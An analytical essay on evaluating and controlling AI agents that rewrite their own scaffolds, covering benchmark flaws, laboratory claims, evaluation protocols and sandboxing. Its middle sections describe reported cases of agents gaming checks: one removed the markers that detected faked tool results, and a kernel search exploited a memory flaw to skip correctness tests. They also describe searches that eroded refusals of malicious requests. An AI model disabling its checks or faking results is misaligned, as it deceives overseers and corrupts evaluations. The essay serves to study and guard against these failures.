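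The first finding, which covers about 82 faulty tasks (16% of the benchmark), affects high scores most. An agent can fix the bug and still fail one of these tasks because the tests require the patch to take a particular form. An agent that scores above about 84% must be passing some faulty tasks, either by luck or because the model has memorized the original fix. A typical sample of 60 tasks would include about ten faulty ones. MGM led HGM by three tasks on this benchmark, so its lead may be weak evidence of which agent writes better code.

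Older results at lower scores are less vulnerable to this problem. The Darwin Gödel Machine's rise from 20% to 50% could have come entirely from tasks outside the group that OpenAI audited. The starting and final agents also used the same model, so exposure to the tasks in training can't by itself explain the difference in their scores.

The model's memory of existing fixes could still have contributed to the gain. A model that partly remembers a fix may fail to apply it with a clumsy editor but succeed with a better one. The gain would then be real, but part of it would come from the scaffold helping the model use what it remembers. The comparison with OpenHands is still fair because both agents used the same model on the same tasks, but neither agent's percentage is a good estimate of how it would do on unfamiliar software.

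The SWE-bench agent's 28.9% on Polyglot is useful evidence because that agent's search didn't use Polyglot, and models have probably seen less of it in training. However, Polyglot also leaves little room for improvement, since MGM's agent scored 93.3% on the full benchmark. SWE-bench Pro is harder, but several searches have already passed 85% on a sample of it. Future comparisons will need harder tasks, preferably ones not published before the model's training ended.

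### Laboratories' figures on automated research

Large AI companies also claim that AI is improving itself, which they usually call "recursive self-improvement", but they don't agree on what the term means. According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some count any AI feedback that helps improve a model, while others require AI to do the whole job on its own. In the same article, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next.

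In September 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development. "Leading" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure depends partly on how those models rated it.

The same month, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern," which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

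Google DeepMind's October report on its model Gemini 4 Argon found no significant speedup in AI research from start to finish, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The assessment drew on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists. AI wrote over 75% of the laboratory's working code, but in September agents handled only 11.9% of code submissions entirely by themselves, up from 7.5% in April, and people had to revise the rest.

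The same report included an index of Gemini's progress based on 92 tests. The index rose by 0.091 points a month before April 2026 and by 0.118 points a month from then on, but this increase of about 30% was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power rather than to help from AI.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google DeepMind, sounded more confident in a Financial Times interview at the end of November. He said that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in its models' capabilities and that people would continue to oversee the process (Mathur, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, 2026). He also credited self-improvement for the faster pace of development (Mint, *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*, 2026). But he gave no figure for the effect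 (unwire.hk, *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督*, 2026), so the October report is still the better evidence on speed.

We can't tell from these figures whether searching for scaffolds works. The share of code or research tasks that AI handles can rise because the model gets better, even if people wrote the whole scaffold by hand. To test whether the search works, a laboratory would have to keep the model fixed, change the scaffold and compare the results, as Zhang and colleagues did.

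GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini* (2026) describes agents at Google DeepMind that test hypotheses, train experimental models and evaluate the results, using computing power they control directly. This resembles the Darwin Gödel Machine's cycle of proposing and testing changes, but it improves the model or its training rather than an agent's design. Sakana AI also separates the two in its plans, listing the Darwin Gödel Machine among its past work on self-improvement but placing agents that rewrite the code of their underlying models in a later phase.

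Faster model development would still make scaffold search less worthwhile if each new model changes which scaffold works best, as happened with the ARC agents, because a discovered design would be useful for less time. Google released four Gemini 4 models within a few months in 2026, while a single Darwin Gödel Machine run on SWE-bench took two weeks.

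## How do these searches go wrong?

Zhang and colleagues describe a run of the Darwin Gödel Machine in which an agent got a perfect score without solving the intended problem. They call this objective hacking.

### Fake test results

The run was an attempt to correct a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). When a conversation gets very long, the model sometimes writes out a tool call and its result as ordinary text instead of calling the tool. In one example, it reported that it had run six Django tests in 0.001 seconds and that all had passed, but no tests had run. The invented result stays in the conversation, so the agent may later take it as proof that its patch works.

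These fake logs are better described as errors that the scaffold failed to catch than as the system hacking its reward function, which is how Sakana AI describes them. A fake log can't raise a SWE-bench score, because the score depends on whether patches pass the benchmark's own tests.

Zhang and colleagues then searched for a scaffold that would prevent them. They ran the search for 150 iterations and tested each agent on only three SWE-bench tasks, reasoning that a model that fakes tool calls on one task will probably do so on others. Each task was worth up to two points:

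- The first point was for a log without fake tool calls.
- The second was available only if the log was clean, and required the model to use tools in all its calls.

An agent's score was its average over the three tasks. To detect faked tool calls, the scaffold wrote special markers into the log whenever a tool really ran. If a marker appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call. The agents were told not to change the markers, and they could not see the checking functions while modifying themselves.

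Agent 96 scored 1.67, the second-highest score. Its ancestors first improved the records of tool calls, which made fake ones easier to recognise. They then tried several fixes, such as deleting a fake call from the text when no tool had run. Zhang and colleagues judge that this agent solved part of the problem honestly.

Agent 114 scored 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. The last modification replaced the marked log entries with a record that held the tool's name, input and result but no markers. The checker then had nothing to find, and the model could still invent results.

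### Why selection favours a broken check

The Decoder's news report *Sakana AI's Darwin-Gödel Machine evolves by rewriting its own code* says that the system "deliberately" removed the markers, but the code change doesn't establish whether this was intentional. A comment in the code reads "Use structured format instead of text markers", which is how a programmer might describe routine tidying. The agent did break an explicit instruction, but models also do that by mistake.

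Selection can favor agents that disable a check, even without any intention to cheat. In a hypothetical search of 200 changes, two stop the model from faking tool calls, and six happen to disable the check that detects the faking. All eight agents get a perfect score, so three-quarters of the top scorers are false successes. Disabling a check is often easier than solving the problem, since a small change to the log format is enough.

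False successes can also spread, because agents with high scores are more likely to become parents. The selection rule in the main experiments excludes agents with perfect scores, so agent 114 may have had no children. If a change had disabled the check on only some tasks, its agent would have been more likely to become a parent, and any descendants would have inherited the fault.

Zhang and colleagues also found that objective hacking was more frequent when the agents could see the checking functions. Hiding the functions therefore seems to help, but agent 114 shows that it is not enough, since the markers were still in code that the agent could edit.

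The finding does not show that the model was trying to cheat, because the model might have treated the checker's code as a description of the task and written whatever satisfied it. Zhang and colleagues give no counts for the two conditions, so the size of the difference is unknown.

### Speed-ups from a faulty test

Three months before it released the Darwin Gödel Machine, Sakana AI had a similar problem with the AI CUDA Engineer, which it announced in February 2025. This system searched for faster kernels, the small programs that do the calculations on a graphics chip. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, it kept an archive of earlier kernels to build on. The company claimed that its kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library.

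Outside analysts could not confirm the speed-ups Sakana AI claimed. In a correction quoted by Halfacree (2025) in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company said that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code", which let it avoid the check for correct answers in a number of cases. The system had also found weaknesses in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana AI apologised, strengthened its tests and promised a revised paper.

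Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the benchmark Sakana AI had used, describes one trick of this kind. A kernel that does nothing can pass if the evaluation reads its output from memory that still holds the correct answer from an earlier calculation. Such a kernel is also very fast, so a search for speed would rank it near the top.

Lange, Sun and colleagues published the revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, in September 2025. They ran a new version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times. When they excluded tasks with exploitable flaws, which made up over 40% of the set, the average fell to 1.49, so including the flawed tasks had roughly doubled the result. Because the system had changed, these figures don't show how much of the original claim was false.

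Some of the misleading kernels gave correct answers. One task ended with a softmax, an operation that rescales a list of numbers so that they add up to 1. Each list contained a single number, so the answer was always 1. A kernel that just wrote 1.0 ran 124 times faster than PyTorch. Another kernel, for multiplying by a diagonal matrix, was 51 times faster mainly because the PyTorch code it was compared with was needlessly slow.

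Gains that don't carry over to other tests seem to be common in automatic code optimisation. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a study of three frontier models listed for the 2026 ICLR conference, compared scores on tests the agents could see with scores on held-out tests. In 73.8% of the KernelBench optimisations, the visible score improved but the held-out score did not. On ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm problems, the share was 46.8%. It also rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100, so longer searches may not bring larger gains.

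These percentages include code that fits the visible tests too closely, as well as tricks like the memory exploit. *Harmony Harness* (2026) gives examples from evolved scaffolds for repairing security bugs. One scaffold treated every bug as a read past the end of a buffer (a block of memory) during text decoding, because that was the kind of bug used in its search. All the methods tested lost some of their apparent security gains on unfamiliar tasks, and one lost all of them.

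### Properties that the score leaves out

A search can also make an agent worse in ways that nobody measures, even when the agent's score is genuine. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents become less safe as they change their own models, memories, tools or workflows.

In one experiment on workflows, AFlow ran for 20 iterations on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, using the model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The search started from a workflow with a single model call and selected only for correct code. The starting workflow refused 36.3% of requests for malicious code from a benchmark called RedCode-Gen, while the best workflow refused 5.6%. The share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

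The evolved workflow generates three answers independently and has a model choose among them. Shao and colleagues found that, although this design looks harmless, the model could choose a more complete answer even when it was more harmful. In one case, it rejected a program that only printed messages and chose one that communicated with an attacker's server.

Refusals may have fallen so far because the workflow refuses only when all three of its calls refuse. If one call refuses 36.3% of the time and the three calls are independent, all three refuse 0.363³ ≈ 4.8% of the time, close to the measured 5.6%. The same workflow written by hand would probably show the same drop. But the search selected this design for its coding score, which didn't penalize the drop in refusals.

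The experiment covers one search with one model, which complied with most harmful requests even before the search. When Shao and colleagues added safety to the instructions for the choosing step, the refusal rate recovered only to 13.1%.

The tool experiment used 25 pairs of tasks and eight models. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as extracting a compressed archive into a folder, and gave the agent a reason to write a reusable tool. The second was similar but contained a danger. For example, a file in the archive might have a path that would make the tool write outside the folder unless it checked paths first. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether the agent had handled the second task safely.

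On average, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases, with rates from 56% to 76% depending on the model. About half of these failures came from a flaw in the tool itself, and the rest from using a sound tool without the necessary checks. Stored tools can therefore carry security flaws into later tasks, but these results don't establish that storing tools makes agents less safe, because no comparison group attempted the second task without a stored tool.

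In a separate test, Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in popular open-source projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The best of six models refused only 7.3% of the time. An explicit instruction to check for safety raised that to 69.0%.

Memory can also make an agent less safe. A coding agent refused 99.4% of malicious requests at first, but 54.4% after it spent three rounds collecting strategies from SWE-bench tasks, which are ordinary software repairs.

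### Do later studies find the same decline?

*SEABench* (2026) provides a larger comparison. Agents that had evolved failed safety tests in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%), while the same agents without evolution failed in 833 (24%), a difference much too large to be due to chance. Task completion improved with evolution in all but one combination of model and evolving component. The safety tests were designed to provoke failures, so the percentages don't predict how often agents would fail in ordinary use.

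*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) measured safety repeatedly while agents stored experience from harmless tasks. Attacks on the agents became more successful early on, and none of the models returned to its original level of safety. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) describes how a skill library could make an agent less safe. An agent might learn a "monitoring" skill from a task whose procedure included an unsafe step, then repeat that step in a harmless monitoring task.

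This decline does not always happen. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports a search that selected agents by a numerical grade. The researchers tested the agents on writing kernels, which the grade did not cover, and counted how often they exploited the scoring. Reward hacking became less frequent along the lineage, but the researchers could not identify which changes were responsible.

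Safety often declines when agents improve themselves for task performance alone, but the evidence from searches over scaffolds is thin. Most of these results concern agents that accumulate memories or skills without searching over rival designs. The AFlow experiment is closer to the methods in this field, but it is a single run.

### What each failure looks like in the archive

A rising score can hide objective hacking and the loss of unmeasured properties. Two other failures, broken descendants and stagnation, are usually easier to see.

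| Failure | What the archive shows | How well documented |
|---|---|---|
| Objective hacking | A high score, sometimes after a sudden jump, with a code change that affects logging or testing | One detailed case for scaffolds, and many in code optimisation |
| Loss of unmeasured properties | Nothing unusual in the scores | One small scaffold experiment, with broader evidence for memory and skills |
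| Broken descendants | Missing children, or children with very low scores | Counted directly in several searches |
| Stagnation | New agents keep arriving, but the best score stays flat | Common, but its causes are often unclear |

A sudden jump in score is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove that something went wrong, since a good new tool can also cause one. Engineers have to read the code change and run a fresh test to find out whether the gain is real. For kernels, they can also check whether a claimed speed is physically possible on the chip.

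Researchers have to run further tests on the stored agents to find a decline that the score doesn't measure. An archive makes this easier because it keeps the earlier agents. If the latest agent refuses fewer malicious requests than the first, testing its ancestors can show which code change came with the drop.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's outer loop discards broken descendants, so they leave fewer traces. It discarded almost half the children in the main SWE-bench run. Researchers who want to study these failures need a log of discarded agents as well as the archive. Even a run's top-scoring agent can have minor damage. The best Polyglot agent had a faulty insertion command, and Meta Agent Search's best puzzle agent had scrambled feedback.

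Stagnation is easy to notice, but its cause is hard to identify. The meta agent may keep returning to its early ideas, as SICA did, or the agents may have reached the limit of what the frozen model can do. The benchmark may also have too few unsolved tasks left to show an improvement. Objective hacking can also stop scores from rising, since no later agent could beat agent 114's perfect score, even by solving the problem properly.

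### What the researchers' inspection could have missed

Zhang and colleagues say they found "no evidence of harmful or malicious behavior" in the agents they generated, and that the changes mainly concerned coding ability. They ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits, and monitored the scores and code changes. Sakana AI says the recorded lineage let the team quickly catch the removal of the markers.

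That hack was relatively easy to recognise, because the researchers had designed the markers and knew what removing them would do. The problem in AFlow's evolved workflow would be much harder to spot by reading the code, because asking for three answers and choosing one looks like good engineering. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent also chooses among several patches, but mainly by test results, so it may not have the same problem. However, Zhang and colleagues don't report testing how their evolved agents respond to malicious requests.

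Inspection could also have missed security flaws in new tools if those flaws show up only with unusual input, like the path hidden in a compressed archive. The benchmark tasks were ordinary programming problems, which were unlikely to expose such flaws. Zhang and colleagues don't describe how closely they read each change or what they looked for. Their statement is therefore good evidence against obvious sabotage in these runs, but weak evidence that the agents remained as safe as the initial agent.

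## How should an agent that rewrites itself be evaluated?

Evaluators of an agent that rewrites itself first have to decide whether to test the model, one finished agent or the whole search, because a test result describes only the system tested.

Testing the model measures what its weights can do with a scaffold the evaluator chooses. This suits a laboratory about to release a model, because users will build their own scaffolds. A company that uses one agent from an archive unchanged needs a test of that agent, with its exact prompts, tools and permissions. But if the agent keeps rewriting itself during use, the tested version will soon be out of date. Evaluators then have to test the search by running it several times and examining the range of agents it produces. The imp@k measure covers part of this by measuring how much a meta agent can improve other agents.

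### How a result goes out of date

Suppose a hypothetical rule requires extra safeguards once a model can solve 40% of a set of SWE-bench tasks. An evaluator tests Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) with the Darwin Gödel Machine's starting agent, gets 20.0% and concludes that the model is well below the limit. Two weeks later, the search has produced an agent that solves 50.0% with the same model, and a check of the model's weights would find no change.

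The evaluator's main mistake was using such a simple scaffold. Testing with the hand-written OpenHands, which scored 51.0% with the same model, would have given the right answer before any search. Similarly, in paper review, the starting hyperagent scored zero only because of its answer format, and the existing hand-written reviewer scored fairly close to the search's median result.

A good hand-written scaffold therefore gives a much better estimate of what a search might reach. But many tasks have no such scaffold, and a search can improve the ones that exist. ELITE, for example, improved even mini-swe-agent without changing the model.

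### The argument for auditing the scaffold

In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) argue that auditors should track changes to the scaffold as well as to the model. They compare the model to a craftsman's hands and the scaffold to his workshop, where better tools let him do more without making his hands more skilful.

The argument depends on the set of changes that an agent can reach with its current tools. Suppose an agent can't tell whether its patches work because one test fails at random. It writes a script that isolates the faulty test and keeps the script for later rounds. It can now check patches that it couldn't check before, so it can reach more changes even though its weights are the same.

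Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues start with an agent that revises its work in rounds. Let V be the quality of the work on a scale from 0 to 1, V₀ its starting value, and ηₜ the gain in round t. If every round brings a gain, the gains can't add up to more than the room that was left:

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ 1 − V₀

An agent that starts at 0.20 can gain at most 0.80. That allows at most 16 gains of 0.05, so the gains must eventually shrink towards zero. Only an agent whose quality has no upper limit could keep making gains of a fixed size.

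They then assume that, in a system with a frozen model, rewriting the scaffold can enlarge the set of reachable changes. They also assume that a model with weights W has a highest quality, V*(W), that it can reach with any scaffold it is able to build. If both assumptions hold, the system must level off at or below V*(W), but it may improve in sudden jumps before then.

### Where the argument is weak

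The mathematical result depends on the score having a maximum, not on which changes the agent can make. On a benchmark scored from 0 to 100%, gains have to shrink even if the agent keeps inventing useful tools forever. An auditor who sees the score level off therefore can't conclude that the scaffold has stopped growing. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that much of the argument depends on the fixed maximum, and that nobody has measured whether either assumption holds.

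The ceiling may also be much higher than the comparison with a craftsman suggests, because a scaffold can contain a program that solves the task without the model. Gödel Agent wrote such a program for the Game of 24, and in another experiment it began calling stronger models. The ceiling is meaningful only if the agent can't switch models or retrain its own, so an auditor has to check which models it can call and whether the original weights have changed.

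Even where the ceiling exists, it offers little reassurance unless someone can show that it lies below the level that would be dangerous.

They also prove that choosing the best answer from several agents can't exceed the ceiling of the best agent. This holds for a single task, but it could mislead someone evaluating an archive, because different agents may be best at different tasks. In the *ReCreate* comparison, five human-designed agents together solved many more tasks than the best of them did alone. With a reliable way to recognise correct answers, an archive could therefore solve more tasks than its top agent. A majority vote is a poor substitute for such a check. In a test by Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, at least half of 30 agents from one model family failed the same 23 of 55 tasks.

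Unlike the theory, the practical advice depends only on the claim that a new scaffold can greatly change what a system does with the same weights, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's results show that it can.

### What the data show

That test used mini-swe-agent on 55 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues gave the agent up to four rounds to revise each patch. They made 1,650 runs with two Claude models and three kinds of feedback. The average gain in the share of tests passed, counting each task's best result so far, was:

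| Model | Second round | Third round | Fourth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.7 points | 3.6 points | 3.3 points |
| Claude Sonnet | 15.6 points | 6.8 points | 2.9 points |

The gains shrink, as the theory predicts, but they would probably shrink even if the theory were wrong. Once the agent solved a task, the program stopped and counted zero gain for the remaining rounds. The remaining tasks were also harder. Because the scaffold never changed, the experiment couldn't show whether a growing scaffold would sustain the gains.

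The other data come from 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company, apparently OnCorps, where the three researchers work. In 70% of the sessions with more than one commit (a saved set of code changes), the amount of code changed fell as the session went on. But human programmers also tended to make big changes first and small corrections later in 9,395 sessions from before AI tools, so the decline doesn't reveal a limit specific to AI. Smaller changes also don't necessarily improve the code less.

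Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues say plainly that these data can't establish the cause. They propose an experiment that might, though they have not run it. It would keep the model fixed and compare four scaffolds:

1. The agent has no tools.
2. It can run tests.
3. It can also search the code.
4. It can also write tools and keep them for later rounds.

Every agent would attempt the same tasks and complete every round, even after a success. The researchers would record the gain per round and the coverage, meaning the share of tasks an agent solves at least once in k attempts. Coverage matters because a better scaffold might only help an agent solve the same tasks sooner. In a hypothetical example, an agent without tools solves 20 of 100 tasks at the first attempt and 45 within 50 attempts. If an agent with tools solves 40 at the first attempt but still 45 within 50, it is more reliable but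 solves no additional tasks. If it solves 65 within 50, it can probably solve tasks that the agent without tools can't.

They predict that coverage will level off with each of the first three scaffolds, though at a higher level where a new tool adds reach. They also predict that only the fourth can raise its own limit during a run. If coverage is the same for all four, they would conclude that auditing the model alone misses nothing in these cases.

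An audit should measure both how many tasks an agent solves at the first attempt and how many it solves at least once in 50 attempts. An agent that goes from 20 to 40 first-attempt successes is more useful, and potentially more dangerous, even if it solves no more tasks within 50 attempts. A user may not be able to tell which of 50 patches is correct, and an attacker may get only one attempt.

### When the search has seen the test

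Leakage occurs when information from the test gets into the agent's design. In the simplest case, the reported score comes from the same tasks that guided the search. Leakage is more direct when the model that proposes changes can read the test itself.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's evaluation on SWE-bench has two problems. Its final score comes from tasks used in the search, and the prompt asking o1 to diagnose a failed task included that task's private tests. The change o1 proposed could therefore carry information from those tests into the agent's code.

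Zhang and colleagues recognise that this could let an agent hard-code solutions. They report that they inspected the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of memorisation or fitting to particular tests. They add that the improvements often carried over to other tasks and models, which suggests the changes were general.

Inspection is good at finding hard-coded answers, but it may miss a general-looking change that o1 derived from the tests. Suppose the private tests for several Django tasks check the exact wording of error messages. After reading them, o1 might propose that the agent always copy the style of existing messages. This is sensible advice for any project, and nothing in the code would show that it came from the tests. But it would raise the score most on projects whose tests check such wording, and most of the tasks in the search came from Django.

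Running the evolved agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same SWE-bench tasks doesn't rule out leakage, because a hint in the scaffold would help any model with those tasks. The agent's gain on Polyglot, which its search didn't use, is much better evidence. It shows that some of the improvement is general, though part of the 30-point gain on SWE-bench could still be specific to that benchmark.

The search used 200 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Testing the starting agent and the best agent on the other 300, which include tasks from projects not used in the search, would have been a cleaner check. At the reported $350 for 60 tasks, testing both agents would have cost about $3,500 or somewhat more, a small part of what the search cost.

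### Separate tasks for learning, choosing and testing

The hyperagent experiments keep these uses apart more carefully. For paper review and mathematics grading, the team drew three sets of 100 tasks:

- Training tasks: the meta agent can read the results and use them to plan changes.
- Validation tasks: the outer loop uses these scores to choose parents, and the team uses them to choose the final agent.
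- Test tasks: neither the task agent nor the meta agent has access to them, and the team uses them only for the final measurement.

The validation set is needed because a meta agent can read which training papers the conference accepted. If it wrote those decisions into its code, the training score would rise but the validation score would not. Validation scores also become less trustworthy after a search has compared many agents on them, so a third set is needed.

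*Hyperagents* has no validation set for coding or robot design, so it uses training scores to choose parent agents in those domains. The robot test uses a different task from the search, which makes it a demanding test of transfer. In coding, the search used 60 Polyglot tasks and left 165 unseen, but the reported final scores match whole numbers of tasks solved out of all 225, so they seem to include the tasks used in the search.

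These splits stop the agents from reading the test, but they can't remove what the foundation model has already memorized, such as published acceptance decisions. They also don't prevent an agent from exploiting weaknesses in the training score, as *Hyperagents* points out.

### A sound protocol

The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* names independent validation as one of the field's central constraints. For a search over scaffolds, a sound evaluation would include these steps:

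1. **Keep the grader outside the code that agents can edit.** The agent hands over its answer, and a separate program scores it. Evaluators should first try the grader on answers they know to be right and wrong. When Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues did this with their own scorer, it rejected the correct patches for 23 of 50 tasks.
2. **Hide the checks from every model that influences the design.** This includes a model that only diagnoses failures. The evidence that the checks rely on also has to be out of the agent's reach, or an agent can disable a check it has never seen, as agent 114 did.
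3. **Set aside test tasks before the search begins.** Evaluators choose the final agent first and use these tasks once. If they go back and choose another agent because of the result, they need new tasks.
4. **Repeat the whole search.** Only another search shows whether the method would find an equally good agent.
5. **Give the baselines the same budget.** They should include independent sampling and a search that always builds on the best agent. The budget should be in money or computing rather than iterations.
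6. **Repeat safety tests along the lineage.** Evaluators give the starting agent, its descendants and the final agent the same malicious requests and the same tasks with hidden dangers. If safety falls, they can see which change came with the drop.

The last step need not be expensive. Six published changes led to the Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent, so evaluators could test seven agents (the starting agent and the version after each change) instead of the whole archive.

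The two systems with the most detailed accounts compare as follows:

| Step | Darwin Gödel Machine | DGM-H |
|---|---|---|
| Separate grader | Probably, in the main experiments | Yes |
| Hidden checks | Hidden from the agent during tasks but shown to o1 | Test tasks hidden from both agents |
| Untouched test tasks | None for SWE-bench, most of the full Polyglot set | Yes, except in coding |
| Repeated searches | Three on Polyglot, one on SWE-bench | Five |
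| Equal budgets | Same iterations, but more than twice the cost of the main baselines | Same iterations, computing not matched |
| Safety tests along the lineage | None described | None described |

The first entry for the Darwin Gödel Machine is uncertain because of the paper's ethics statement. The statement limits self-modification to "the agent's own Python codebase and evaluation harnesses", which could mean that agents were allowed to edit the harnesses. The rest of the paper describes changes only to the agent's own code.

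Other searches have followed some of these steps but not others. Meta Agent Search had separate test puzzles on ARC, but Hu and colleagues also used them to pick which agents to report. The longest run of the Huxley-Gödel Machine left no tasks in its benchmark untouched. The ELITE experiments included repeated searches and untouched benchmarks, but the budgets were unequal.

Not every claim needs all six steps. A good grader and untouched tasks may be enough to show that one agent is better than another. Showing that a search method is better than others also requires repeated searches and equal budgets. A company that wants to deploy the agent needs the safety tests, even if it doesn't care how the search method compares with others.

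### When to test again

Large AI companies already use scaffolds when they test their models for dangerous capabilities. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues examined the safety frameworks of OpenAI (April 2025 version), Google DeepMind (April 2026) and Anthropic (July 2026). They quote OpenAI's commitment to test "with the best presently-available scaffolds" and a similar one from Google DeepMind. They object that the rules for when to test again mostly refer to the model's training.

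Google DeepMind says it reassesses a model after a post-training run. Anthropic says it does so after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" or six months of accumulated post-training enhancements. OpenAI's framework also covers agentic systems that represent "a substantial increase in the capability frontier", including important ones that it uses only internally.

A search like the one in the worked example could finish without triggering an assessment under any of the three rules. It involves no training run, so a rule based on training would not apply. A six-month limit would cover it only if better scaffolds count as enhancements, and even then the search could finish months before the next assessment. OpenAI's rule comes closest to covering it, because a new agent can trigger the rule without retraining. But the rule depends on the company's judgment of what is substantial, and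 an agent that only matched OpenHands would hardly have advanced the frontier.

OpenAI describes the result of any one-time test as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Anthropic's framework says that evaluation science can't yet predict how large a safety margin should be. A margin could work if scaffold gains were small and predictable, but on SWE-bench the same evolved scaffold helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet about four times as much as o3-mini.

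Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose that auditors watch whether an agent is expanding its own scaffold. This is hard to turn into a rule because they give no clear test for when an ordinary action becomes an expansion. For example, writing a unit test is routine programming, but running it can let the agent check patches it couldn't check before. A rule that counted every such step as an expansion would require constant reassessment.

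Evaluators could instead match the amount of testing to the size of the change. Each new agent in the archive could take a short set of capability and safety tests. Evaluators would run a full assessment when an agent gains a new kind of tool, access to another model or wider permissions, when its score jumps, or before anyone deploys it. Small changes can add up, so evaluators should also run a full assessment after a set number of them, even if none stands out.

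Such a rule requires a record of what changed. Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute, defines an agent's tools and setup in files that evaluators can compare between versions. According to Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, Inspect does not track whether an agent has expanded what it can do during a task. If an agent writes and keeps its own tools, evaluators would have to save the scaffold before and after the test.

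## How can such a search be kept under control?

A search runs new code long before anyone has properly evaluated it. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a child agent can run shell commands as soon as its parent has written it. Zhang and colleagues therefore used several safeguards, and the *Hyperagents* team used much the same ones.

### Limits on running agents

Both teams ran their agents in sandboxes, isolated environments that keep a program away from the host computer's files. If an agent deletes the wrong folder or breaks its own code, researchers can throw the sandbox away. This works only if people set up the sandbox correctly and the isolation software has no flaw that an agent can exploit. In 2026, test environments meant to be isolated failed at several AI laboratories, though none of the systems involved were archive searches. A sandbox also offers no protection once people start using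 an agent outside it, and the agent's tools will still have any security flaws they had inside. Zhang and colleagues did not deploy their agents in real development environments, and they discourage others from running them without a sandbox.

Time limits stop an agent stuck in a loop before it uses up the computer's resources. The hyperagents also had memory and computing limits. But a time limit may not stop a harmful command, which can take only a fraction of a second, or a fault that builds up over many short runs.

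Restricting network access makes it harder for an agent to attack other computers, send data out or download answers. In these experiments, the foundation models ran on their providers' servers, so researchers could not cut the connection completely. They also have to control what passes through it, or an agent might call a stronger model, as Gödel Agent did. In *Evolution Under Fire* (2026), which evolves scaffolds to make agents more secure, all model requests and tool actions pass through interfaces that the evaluator controls.

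The Darwin Gödel Machine also had a narrow task, since its agents could only modify their own code to do better on coding benchmarks. This makes suspicious changes easier to spot. For example, a new function that contacts an unknown server has no obvious place in a tool for fixing Django bugs. But a search with a narrow task can still change how agents behave outside that task. AFlow's search used only harmless programming problems, yet its best workflow refused far fewer requests for malicious code.

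### Records and human review

The archive records each agent's parent and what changed between them. *Hyperagents* also published logs of every prompt, tool call, output and failure. These records can't prevent the first harmful action, but if an agent turns out to have a dangerous tool, researchers can use them to find the change that introduced it and return to an earlier version.

However, a family tree can miss some of what agents inherit. A hyperagent's meta agent can read the whole archive, so it may copy a faulty tool from an agent that isn't its ancestor. Removing the faulty agent and all its descendants would leave that copy in place. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey based on 683 papers, warns that stopping one harmful event doesn't prove that its cause is gone. The survey found little evidence on how to repair an agent's descendants, or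 on whether a problem returns once the agents start adapting again.

Both teams also say that people oversaw the experiments. Human involvement in self-modifying programs goes back at least to EURISKO, a 1980s program that rewrote its own problem-solving rules. Ren and colleagues note that its success depended heavily on a user who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules. Such close supervision limits a search to the speed of a person's work.

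Reviewers can read a change to a scaffold, whereas a change to a model's weights is just a long list of numbers. But in the main hyperagent experiment, DGM-H ran five times for 100 iterations, producing up to 500 new programs. Reviewing them at 15 minutes each would take 125 hours, or about three working weeks. Reading only the lineage of the final agent would be much quicker, and may be enough for someone who just wants to use that agent, but it would miss harmful changes in other agents, which also run code during the search.

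A change can also have effects that are hard to see by reading it. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) cites a report about an OpenClaw agent that began deleting a user's emails. The user had told it to ask before acting, but the agent lost this instruction when it compressed a long conversation. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent also summarises old messages. A reviewer would probably see the summariser as a sensible improvement, and would need to test it in a long conversation to find out whether it keeps safety instructions.

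Sheth and colleagues suggest screening everything with automatic monitors that use little compute and passing suspicious cases to people or more capable systems. They also suggest a complexity budget to limit how much can change from one version to the next. Smaller changes would be easier to read, but a budget could rule out useful rewrites, and several small changes can still combine into a harmful one.

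### How much of the improver should agents be able to edit?

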